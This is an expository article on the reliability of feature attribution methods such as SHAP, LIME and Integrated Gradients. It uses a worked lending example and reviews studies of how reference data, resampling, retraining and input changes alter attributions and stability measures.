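# How reliable feature attributions are across inputs and datasets, and what decision boundaries they imply

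## What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine learning model, and each score represents the part that feature played in a single prediction. Developers use these lists to find faults in models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also lists clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the applications. There is legal demand for explanations too, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing right to one.

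An attribution describes one prediction, but readers often want to draw broader conclusions from it. Whether those conclusions are justified depends on what the numbers measure, which varies by method.

### A lender with two features

A model, for present purposes, is a function f that takes a row of numbers x (the features) and returns one number, the model's score. Suppose a lender uses two features, yearly income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both in thousands of dollars:

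f(x) = 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 40

The lender approves anyone who scores above zero and refuses everyone else, so the two classes are "approve" and "refuse". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches between classes, here the line x₁ = 20 + 2x₂. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores −20, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 10, and scores 10.

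Feature attributions normally explain a model's score rather than the class it predicts. An applicant who scores −20 gets the same class as one who scores −0.1, but is much further from the decision boundary.

### Four methods

The simplest method is the input gradient, the slope of the score in the direction of each feature:

φⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ at the input x

This is the rate at which the score changes under a very small change to feature j. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. The paper started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters. It then replaced the deep network with its first-order Taylor approximation at a given image, which is a linear function that closely matches the network near that image.

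LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, LIME generates artificial inputs z around x, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple model g to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance, so the weight π(z) is larger for samples nearer x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The fitted g is a local surrogate, a simple approximation of the model near x. When g is linear, its coefficients are the attribution.

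The z′ in the formula is a simplified version of z, made of zeros and ones. For text, it records which words are present. For tables, the standard software divides each feature into bins, and z′ records whether the sampled value fell into the same bin as the applicant's. The resulting attribution therefore applies to a range of values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives the example "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8".

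SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the score as the payoff. This requires a value function v(S), the score one would expect knowing only the features in the set S:

v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]

A common approximation keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S and fills in the others from reference data, the inputs against which the method compares her. With d features in total, the attribution is

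φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected score moves when j arrives, and average over all possible orders.

In the loan example, income and debt can be added in only two orders. Before anything is known about the applicant, the expected score is 10. Adding her income first raises it to 20, and adding her debt then lowers it to −20. In the other order, debt lowers the score from 10 to −30, and income then raises it to −20. Income adds 10 and debt subtracts 40 in both orders, so SHAP attributes +10 to income and −40 to debt. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so when there are many features, software has to sample the sets or exploit the structure of the model.

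Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input with a single reference input x′, the baseline. For images this might be an all-black picture. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance covered in each feature:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different answers for different reference data.

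For images, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heat map from the grids of activations Aᵏ in a network's last convolutional layer. It weights each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, then sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ). For the VGG network, the map has 14 by 14 cells.

### The linear case

The lender's model is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. On such a model, all four methods return the weights, up to an explicit rescaling.

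| Method | Attribution to feature j | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | wⱼ | 2 | −4 |
| LIME fitted to raw values | wⱼ | 2 | −4 |
| LIME fitted to bins | wⱼ × a factor set by the bin and the sampling | varies | varies |
| SHAP | wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ) | +10 | −40 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | wⱼ × xⱼ | +100 | −80 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the average applicant | wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ) | +10 | −40 |

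The derivations are short. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing and Integrated Gradients reduces to the weight times the distance. In the SHAP formula, v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S) differ only in feature j, provided one fills in the missing features independently of the known ones, and every term in the sum is wⱼ(xⱼ − average). (Lundberg and Lee's corollary prints the starting value as the model's constant, here −40. That would bring the total to −70. The starting value that works is the average prediction, 10.)

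*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) checked this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. Over 100 test points, plain gradients recovered the model's weights. LIME, a SHAP variant and Integrated Gradients recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

The rescaling can mislead a reader who doesn't know about it. For this applicant, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros ranks income above debt, while SHAP and the gradient put debt first. An applicant with an income of exactly 45 would get a SHAP attribution of zero for income, although every extra thousand dollars would still add two points to the score. An applicant with a debt of only 5 would get +20 for debt, but this doesn't mean that borrowing more would help. Even here, the sign and size of a SHAP attribution describe a comparison with the average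 applicant, and the reader has to divide the attribution by the distance from the average to recover the effect of a change.

LIME's factor is harder to interpret. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives it for a version of tabular LIME with normally distributed samples. The factor is the difference between the average sampled value inside the applicant's bin and the average outside it, after weighting for proximity. This difference varies between features, so the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ received coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. The difference can also be zero, as happened when narrowing the proximity weighting from a width of 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation, although the model relied on it as much as before. The rescaling is simpler for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that a word's coefficient is roughly 1.36 times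 its weight in the model times its TF-IDF value, a measure of how prominent the word is in the document.

Unless the factor is zero, as in these cases, a reader who knows the rescaling can undo it. The weights and the single score of −20 then determine the whole model, so one explanation gives the exact decision boundary. The applicant needs 20 more points, which means 10 thousand more in income or 5 thousand less in debt. The same weights apply to every other applicant.

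### When the model is not linear

When a model's response to a feature is curved, or its features interact, there is no single list of weights for an attribution to recover. Günther and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for attribution methods cover simple settings, such as linear models and sums of one-feature functions, whereas people mostly want explanations for complicated models. The reliability of attributions for those models is therefore in question.

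SHAP and Integrated Gradients do keep two properties on any model (with mild smoothness conditions for the latter). Completeness is the rule that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference data:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the reference data

For the applicant, SHAP's attributions of +10 and −40 sum to −30, which is her score of −20 minus the average score of 10. The gradient's values of 2 and −4 sum to −2, which is neither her score nor its difference from the average. LIME's attributions aren't guaranteed to sum to that difference either. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the surrogate's output generally differs from the model's score at the explained input, even when the model is linear.

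Linearity, as Sundararajan and colleagues state it, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. If the lender averages two scoring models, each feature's attribution must be the average of its attributions in the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues use a version for models that are sums of one-feature functions, where each feature must get the same attribution it would get from its own function alone.

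These rules do not settle what an attribution means. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley formula gives each feature half. Both answers are complete and both methods are linear. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Adding further rules can leave only one formula. Lundberg and Lee proved a result of this kind for Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provided four for Integrated Gradients, after other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. But proving that only one formula obeys certain rules does not show that its output answers a loan applicant's question.

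Gradients and the complete methods can give very different values for the same input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. At x = 1, the gradient is about 0.034, while Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives 0.993. Both values are correct. If x is a person's income in hundreds of thousands of dollars and f(x) is their score, the gradient is small because a raise would barely change the score, and the Integrated Gradients value is large because nearly all of the score comes from having an income rather than none.

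Han and colleagues showed that all these methods except Grad-CAM fit a linear model to the complex one over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Han and colleagues also proved that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the distance between the complex model and the nearest linear one. For the lender's model that distance is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that an explanation must have any error.

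### Faithfulness, stability and locality

Faithfulness and stability are separate standards for judging an attribution, though they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the attribution matches what the model does when someone changes or removes features. Stability is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. A method that returned 2 and −4 for every applicant of every lender would be perfectly stable, but faithful only by chance. An unstable attribution can also be faithful. If a model has a kink between two nearly identical applicants, with a steep slope on one side and a flat one on the other, their gradients will differ sharply because the model's slope does, and both will be correct.

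Faithfulness also depends on how the features are changed. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data by altering the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measuring how far the prediction moved. Gradients did best when the change was small random noise, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the features were set to zero. A claim that a method is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change.

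All of these are local explanations, which concern one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model across a whole population. Ribeiro and colleagues stated explicitly that local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness, since a feature can matter a great deal near one input and very little overall. The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour right next to the input, and LIME gives most weight to samples close by. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, however, draw on the model's behaviour at reference inputs that may be far away, so their output does not describe the applicant's immediate surroundings.

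### Carrying an attribution further

Suppose the lender's model is now a neural network, and the applicant receives the same attribution as before: +10 for income, −40 for debt. She may assume that running the software again would give the same list, but the results can differ if the method relies on random samples. Her neighbour, who earns slightly more, may think the list also explains his own refusal. A loan officer who has seen a few dozen such lists may conclude that debt is the main factor in the model's decisions, even for high earners, whom none of the lists covered. The lender may open a branch in another city, where incomes and debts differ, and expect the explanations to still apply. The applicant probably wants to know what would get her approved. She may read −40 as advice to pay off debt, which treats the attribution as a guide to where the decision flips.

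## Why one input can receive several attributions

The refused applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and a score of −20. The lender can get a different attribution for her without changing any of these numbers, by choosing other reference data, rerunning the software or retraining the model.

### Changing the reference data

Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, show how much SHAP scores depend on the reference data with a model that adds up four numbers:

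f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The input (1, 2, 3, 4) scores 10. All the weights are 1, so each feature's SHAP attribution is its value minus its average in the reference data.

| Reference data | Average prediction | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean of 5 for every feature | 20 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 100 random rows, values from 0 to 10 | 20.36 | −3.85 | −3.23 | −2.34 | −0.93 |

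Every row satisfies completeness, apart from rounding. Yet x₄ is the most important feature against a baseline of zeros and the least important against a mean baseline of 5. Every attribution also changes sign between the two baselines, even though the model treats the four features identically in both cases.

Geada and colleagues find the scores against zeros more intuitive, since each feature then contributes its own value. They add that picking zeros required knowing how the model works, which people who need an explanation usually don't. For a house-price model trained on Californian data, they tried four backgrounds (sets of reference data). A random sample, a set of 100 cluster centres and the full training set of 16,512 rows gave similar attributions. They built the fourth from inputs that the model prices at the lowest value in the data. Nearly every feature had a positive score against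 this background, because nearly everything about an ordinary house makes it more expensive than the cheapest ones.

These attributions can all be correct. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that a SHAP attribution explains why the model gave one result rather than another, and that the background determines which results are compared. The lender's applicant got +10 for income and −40 for debt against the average applicant. Suppose that accepted applicants in circumstances like hers average an income of 55 and a debt of 15. Against them, she gets −10 for income and −20 for debt. Her income is an advantage compared with the average applicant but a disadvantage compared with people who narrowly got a loan. If she wants to know why she was refused when similar people were accepted, she needs the second comparison.

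The reply is sound, but it only helps if the explanation states its background. An applicant who sees only "+10 for income" can't tell which group they are being compared with.

### What the model does far away

Reference data can also make an explanation depend on how the model behaves far from the input being explained. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated three groups of patients, with two measurements per patient. Group A had 1,000 patients, and groups B and C had 5,000 each. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome followed the rule y = x₁ + 0.2x₂. In the second, only group C followed a different rule.

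A patient at (0, 0), the centre of group A, fell under the same rule in both datasets. SHAP gave both features positive scores for this patient's prediction in the first dataset, but in the second, the score for x₁ rose and the score for x₂ became negative. This happened both with trained neural networks and with models that applied the true rules directly, so training errors can't explain it.

Completeness makes some change of this kind almost unavoidable. The prediction at (0, 0) stayed the same, but group C's new rule changed the average prediction, so the total of the attributions had to change too. Gajewski and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP. In Albini's view, the correct answer changed because the patient's comparison group did. Either way, the experiment shows that the SHAP scores can't be read as a description of how the model behaves near this patient.

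VARSHAP, their alternative, adds random noise centred on the explained input and measures how much the variance of the prediction falls when each feature is held fixed. Its scores at (0, 0) were more consistent across the two datasets, as were LIME's. But because they are based on variance, the scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. On a linear model, the score for feature j is −wⱼ² times the variance of the noise. With noise of variance 1, the lender's applicant would get −4 for income and −16 for debt, even though income raises her score and debt lowers it.

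### Filling in the missing features

Even with fixed reference data, there are two ways to compute v(S), the expected score when only the features in S are known. A marginal value function fills in the missing features from all reference rows, while a conditional value function uses only those that share the known values.

The choice can reverse a sign. Suppose that people with an income of 50 owe 12 on average, and that people with a debt of 20 earn 55 on average. The conditional expected scores for the applicant are then:

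- 10 when nothing is known
- 12 when only her income is known (2 × 50 − 4 × 12 − 40)
- −10 when only her debt is known (2 × 55 − 4 × 20 − 40)
- −20 when both are known

Income adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, −4. Debt gets −26. The marginal attributions were +10 for income and −40 for debt. Income now counts against her because people with her debt usually earn more than she does.

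A feature that the model doesn't use can also have a nonzero conditional value. If people with many credit cards tend to owe more, learning that an applicant has six cards lowers her expected score, even though the formula doesn't include the number of cards. The marginal value of such a feature is always zero. But computing marginal values requires running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with an enormous debt, where its output may be meaningless. A lender checking which inputs the formula uses has reason to prefer marginal values, while conditional values may be preferable for studying what can be learned from the features about people's likely scores.

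### Running the software again

A method is repeatable if it gives the same attribution each time it is run on the same input. Input gradients and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline have no random step, so they repeat exactly. LIME and most general-purpose SHAP software draw random samples, so their attributions can change between runs. SHAP software often uses only 100 reference rows because it has to run the model once for every combination of a reference row and a feature set. With 1,024 feature sets, that is 102,400 runs for one explanation.

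Attributions computed from two random samples of the same training data are meant to answer the same question, so the contrastive reply doesn't justify differences between them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured those differences on four datasets. One random seed controlled model training and another controlled the choice of 100 reference rows. Keeping the model fixed, they explained each test case five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare.

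They compared each pair in several ways. Euclidean distance measures how much the scores changed. Top-three disagreement is the fraction of features in either top three that are not in both. It is 0 when the two sets match and 0.5 when one feature has been replaced.

To judge whether a distance was large, they used two null models, which generate random attributions for comparison. For Euclidean distance, the null model splits a total score of 0.4 randomly among the features, with most of it going to the top third. For rankings, it scrambles a shared order twice, and the probability of each scrambled order π falls with the number of feature pairs it reverses:

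P(π) ∝ q^(number of reversed pairs), with q between 0.3 and 0.5

The baseline is the lowest typical distance that the null model produces across its settings.

These are the results for an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs above the top-three baseline | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
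| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The share of pairs above the Euclidean baseline rounds to zero on all four datasets. The contrast with the top-three results is partly explained by the baselines not being equally strict. The top-three baseline is below 0.5, so replacing a single feature is enough to exceed it. The Euclidean baseline for ten features is about 0.125, on a scale where the model's output is a probability. On Give Me Some Credit, attributions from random samples were typically only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with the full training data. Many scores were so close together that even these small differences changed their order.

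The leading-feature figures don't depend on a null model. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature was fairly stable, and most changes happened lower in the ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, 67.7% of people had at least two different leading features across five runs. A lender who reports only the main reason for a refusal would often report a different one after a rerun.

Attributions for one German Credit applicant varied widely between runs. The model gave a 94% probability that the applicant was a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. Across five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four runs out of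 five.

A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a repeatable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Attributions were generally less repeatable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had less repeatable attributions for the confident ones. A possible reason is that only 6.7% of people in that dataset default. A confident prediction of "no default" is therefore close to the average prediction, so there is little difference to divide among the features, and the resulting small scores are easy to reorder.

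### What better sampling fixes

Replacing the random rows with cluster centres found by the K-means algorithm greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it moved the attributions away from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons with K-means, against 6% with random rows. A model can respond differently to a cluster centre than to the people it represents. In the house-price experiment, K-means attributions were close to the full-data ones, so the size of this shift depends on the model and dataset, and it can't be judged from repeatability alone.

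Larger random background samples reduce the variation without changing the quantity being estimated. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a neural network on intensive-care records and drew 100 background samples of each size. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. Rankings improved more slowly, with a score for matching neighbouring features in the order rising from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The most and least important features changed rank less than those in the middle. The study covered one model and one dataset, but the direction agrees with sampling theory, in which halving the typical error takes about four times as many rows.

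Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern on Give Me Some Credit, where the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, the share fell to roughly zero when they used all the training data. On German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for neural networks with the full data. The software was also sampling from the 65,536 possible sets of 16 features.

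Using a larger background is more practical for one person than for a whole population. Computing attributions for 9,000 people with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per person. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so 1,600 rows would take about sixteen days for everyone but under three minutes for a single refused applicant.

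When more sampling would take too long, the software can still report the uncertainty. A credible interval is a range that contains the attribution with a stated probability, given the samples drawn so far. If the intervals for income and debt overlap heavily, their order is unreliable. Hwang and colleagues point out that the evaluation of one Bayesian method for producing such intervals didn't test whether rankings agreed. They recommend reporting the range of each feature's ranks over several runs. Neither kind of range accounts for the choice of reference data, so both can be narrow even when the comparison group is wrong.

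### Retraining the model

Unlike resampling, retraining produces a new model, which may use different features. Suppose the lender also records tax paid, which is always a fifth of income. One training run might produce 2 × income − 4 × debt − 40, and another 10 × tax − 4 × debt − 40. The two models make the same prediction for every applicant. With marginal SHAP, the first gives the applicant +10 for income and nothing for tax, while the second gives +10 for tax and nothing for income, and each attribution is faithful to its own model.

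Real features are rarely exact copies, but correlation has a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds and explained on the same test set. The ranking was unstable for 102 pairs of features (23%). When the split between training and test data also varied, the number rose to 162.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, propose a way to measure how much the attributions for one image differ between image classifiers trained on different data. They divide the data into five parts and train five models, each without a different part. For every image, they compare the attribution from the model that never saw it with the attributions from the models that did. They define the distance between two attributions as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

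Their first measure, MeGe, is 1 / (1 + average distance), taken over cases where both models classify the image correctly. (With this distance the formula can't go below 0.5, yet the paper prints values as low as 0.36, so its printed scores must involve some further step.) Their second measure, ReCo, also uses cases where only one of the two models is right. It looks for a threshold γ that separates the two groups of distances:

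ReCo = max over γ of [share of distances up to γ where both models are right + share of distances above γ where only one is right − 1]

A score of 1 means that attributions are always similar when both models are right and always different when one is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.64 with a standard network, while plain gradients scored 0.15 and Integrated Gradients 0.11. The choice of model affected the scores as much as the choice of method. With networks of similar accuracy whose output can't change faster than their input, plain gradients reached 0.81 and Integrated Gradients 0.60.

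Fel and colleagues also damaged their models by randomising weights or mislabelling training images. MeGe and ReCo scores fell, but a standard faithfulness score hardly changed. This is expected if faithfulness measures how well an attribution matches its own model, however bad that model is.

More recent work has found large differences in attributions even between models that are almost equally accurate. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model with nine different seeds. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. They then measured how much the top 20% of features overlapped between any two models. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 20%. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. LIME's overlap was often barely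 above chance, partly because LIME itself uses random sampling.

Shen and colleagues treat low overlap as a failure of the attribution methods because they assume that equally accurate models rely on similar features. The tax example shows why this assumption is doubtful. A speaker's gender is audible throughout a recording, so two models could identify it correctly from different moments. This would also explain why Shen and colleagues found much higher overlap when the task was to recognise a spoken command and the method removed whole words, since a command usually depends on a few particular words.

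Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested the role of such clues directly. They fine-tuned 200 language models per setting and explained them with a deterministic method. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James", attributions from different models were almost perfectly correlated. When the second class had a random word in place of "James", the correlation for that class dropped to around 0.7, because the models could recognise it only by the absence of "John", which an attribution can't highlight.

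Attributions also vary with the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models with equivalent predictions but different designs can imply different changes for a person who wants another outcome. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP attributions more than resampling did on their two small datasets, but less on their two large ones.

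### Averaging over retrained models

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, deal with retraining by doing a lot of it. They draw a new training set from the original data with replacement, fit a new model, compute SHAP values for the rows left out, and repeat this up to 1,000 times. In each round, a feature's total is the sum of the sizes of its SHAP values over those rows. Its final score is

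RoSHAPⱼ = (1 − P₀ⱼ) · mⱼ² / sⱼ

where P₀ⱼ is the share of rounds in which the total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the other totals, and sⱼ is the standard deviation. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 if it is never inactive. One with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 12 scores only 12.

RoSHAP helps most when there are many features and few examples. In a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, three splits of the data all produced perfect classification scores but different top-three genes. In a simulation with 10 real signals among 1,000 features, a single SHAP run gave the strongest signal a score of zero. RoSHAP ranked that signal first after 1,000 rounds and second after 10 rounds, and placed eight of the ten signals in its top twelve both times.

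This is an improvement for a researcher deciding which genes to test, because the researcher wants to learn about the disease rather than any one model. It is less useful to the refused applicant, because a RoSHAP score ranks features over a whole dataset and many models, while the lender used only one model to refuse her. If that model relied on tax and most of the others relied on income, the average would hide the feature that decided her case.

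## What it means for an attribution to be stable

Suppose the lender settles on one model, one set of reference data and a method with no random step. The refused applicant's attribution is now fixed, but she may still wonder whether it applies to her neighbour, who earns slightly more. A stable attribution, which barely moves when the input changes slightly, seems safer to carry over. (Some researchers use the word differently. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times on the same input and find the largest k for which the scores of the top k features stay clearly apart. That is a measure of repeatability.)

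### Two nearly identical applicants

Suppose the lender uses a second model to set credit limits:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The limit is income minus debt, or zero if the debt is larger, with everything in units of $100,000. The lender refuses anyone whose limit would be below $1,000.

The lender refuses both Ana and Ben. Ana earns $100,000 and owes $99,900, so her input is (1, 0.999) and her limit is $100. Ben earns $99,900 and owes $100,000, so his input is (0.999, 1) and his limit is zero.

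| Method | Ana: income, debt | Ben: income, debt |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1, −0.999 | 0, 0 |
| SHAP, baseline of zeros | 0.5005, −0.4995 | 0.4995, −0.4995 |

An extra dollar of income raises Ana's limit by a dollar, and an extra dollar of debt lowers it by a dollar, so her gradient is 1 for income and −1 for debt. Ben is $100 short of getting any credit, so neither change affects his limit and his gradient is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from (0, 0) to each applicant, and income exceeds debt all along the line to Ana but nowhere on the line to Ben. For SHAP, Ana's income adds 1 if it comes before her debt and 0.001 if it comes after, which averages to 0.5005. Ben's income adds 0.999 if it comes before his debt and 0 if it comes after, which averages to 0.4995.

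### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input, and search for the worst case nearby:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The local Lipschitz ratio is the change in the attribution divided by the change in the input, so a high value means low stability. Between Ana and Ben, the gradient changes by 1.41 and the input by 0.00141, so the ratio is 1,000. Integrated Gradients also has a ratio of about 1,000, while SHAP's is 0.71. When the features are categories, values between them mean little, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the comparison input x′ only from real rows of the test data.

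They describe the ratio as unitless and use it to compare methods, but for gradients it depends on the units of the features. If the lender records everything in dollars, Ana and Ben are 141 apart instead of 0.00141. Their gradients still differ by 1.41, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 0.01. SHAP's ratio stays at 0.71, because its attributions are now in dollars too. So by this ratio, the gradient is far less stable than SHAP in the original units but far more stable in dollars.

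Random sampling can also make attributions look unstable. If two runs of LIME on the same input typically differ by 0.01, then for two inputs 0.0001 apart, the ratio of attribution change to input distance will be around 100, even if the model is linear.

Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoids the division:

SENS(x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y within a distance r of x

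The max-sensitivity of Ana's gradient is 1.41 if r is more than about $71, her distance from the line where income equals debt, and zero if r is less. The Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit here, because if Ana and Ben each had a gap of t between income and debt, their ratio would be 1/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks. Many neural networks are built from functions like max(0, ·), so their gradients have the same problem. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, and random sampling is enough to estimate it.

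Both measures capture the worst case, which is appropriate if someone might tamper with the input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average change Δ under ordinary disturbances and converts it into a score of 1 / (1 + Δ). The two approaches give very different results for an applicant who earns $100,000 and owes $90,000. If r is $10,000, the max-sensitivity of her gradient is again 1.41. But if her income and debt each vary randomly with a standard deviation of $3,000, her debt exceeds her income less than 1% of the time, so the average change is about 0.013 and the score is 0.99.

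Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, work with percentages and compare the change in the attribution with a change in the model. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

with a small minimum value for the denominator, to prevent division by zero. Relative representation stability replaces the denominator with the percentage change in the network's internal activations. Relative output stability uses the absolute change in the model's scores before they become probabilities (the logits). All three allow only prediction-preserving changes, which leave the predicted class the same.

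Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, put the model's output into the definition of a similar input. An input x′ is similar to x if it lies within a distance ρ and its logit for the class predicted at x is within δ of the original. Their measure, output-similarity robustness, is the average change in the attribution over such inputs:

OSR(x) = E ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

The last column of this table compares Ana's gradient with Ben's. Here we treat the credit limit as the model's logit and assume the network has one internal unit, which computes max(0, x₁ − x₂).

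| Measure | Change in attribution | Divided by | Condition on x′ besides closeness | Ana to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | largest | distance between inputs | none | 1,000 |
| Max-sensitivity | largest | nothing | none | 1.41 |
| Relative input stability | largest, in percent | percentage change in input | same class | 1,000 |
| Relative representation stability | largest, in percent | percentage change in activations | same class | 1.41 |
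| Relative output stability | largest, in percent | absolute change in logits | same class | 1,414 |
| Output-similarity robustness | average | nothing | same class, logit within δ | 1.41 |

The relative measures, except output stability, don't depend on the units of income and debt in the same way. But the relative measures are undefined when Ben is the starting point, because his gradient is zero and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

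The result for internal activations is low because the internal unit goes from 0.001 to 0, a change of 100%, and the gradient also changes by 100% in each feature. The attribution therefore changed about as much as the internal activations did, but far more than the output, which hardly changed.

### The argument for stability

The usual argument for stability is that when two inputs are similar and the model treats them alike, their explanations should also be alike. This assumes that an explanation is meant to describe how the model treats an input.

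Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two more specific reasons. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant around that point. And if the explanation is used in place of the model to predict what happens nearby, it has to remain accurate over that area.

The first premise fails if "similar" is defined too broadly. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) scores a model by the similarity of SHAP values between inputs with the same label. Under the lender's original linear model, SHAP gave the refused applicant +10 for income and −40 for debt. Someone with an income of 15 thousand and no debt is also refused, with values of −60 for income and +40 for debt. The cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.74, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Yet both lists are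 correct, because the first applicant was refused for owing too much and the second for earning too little.

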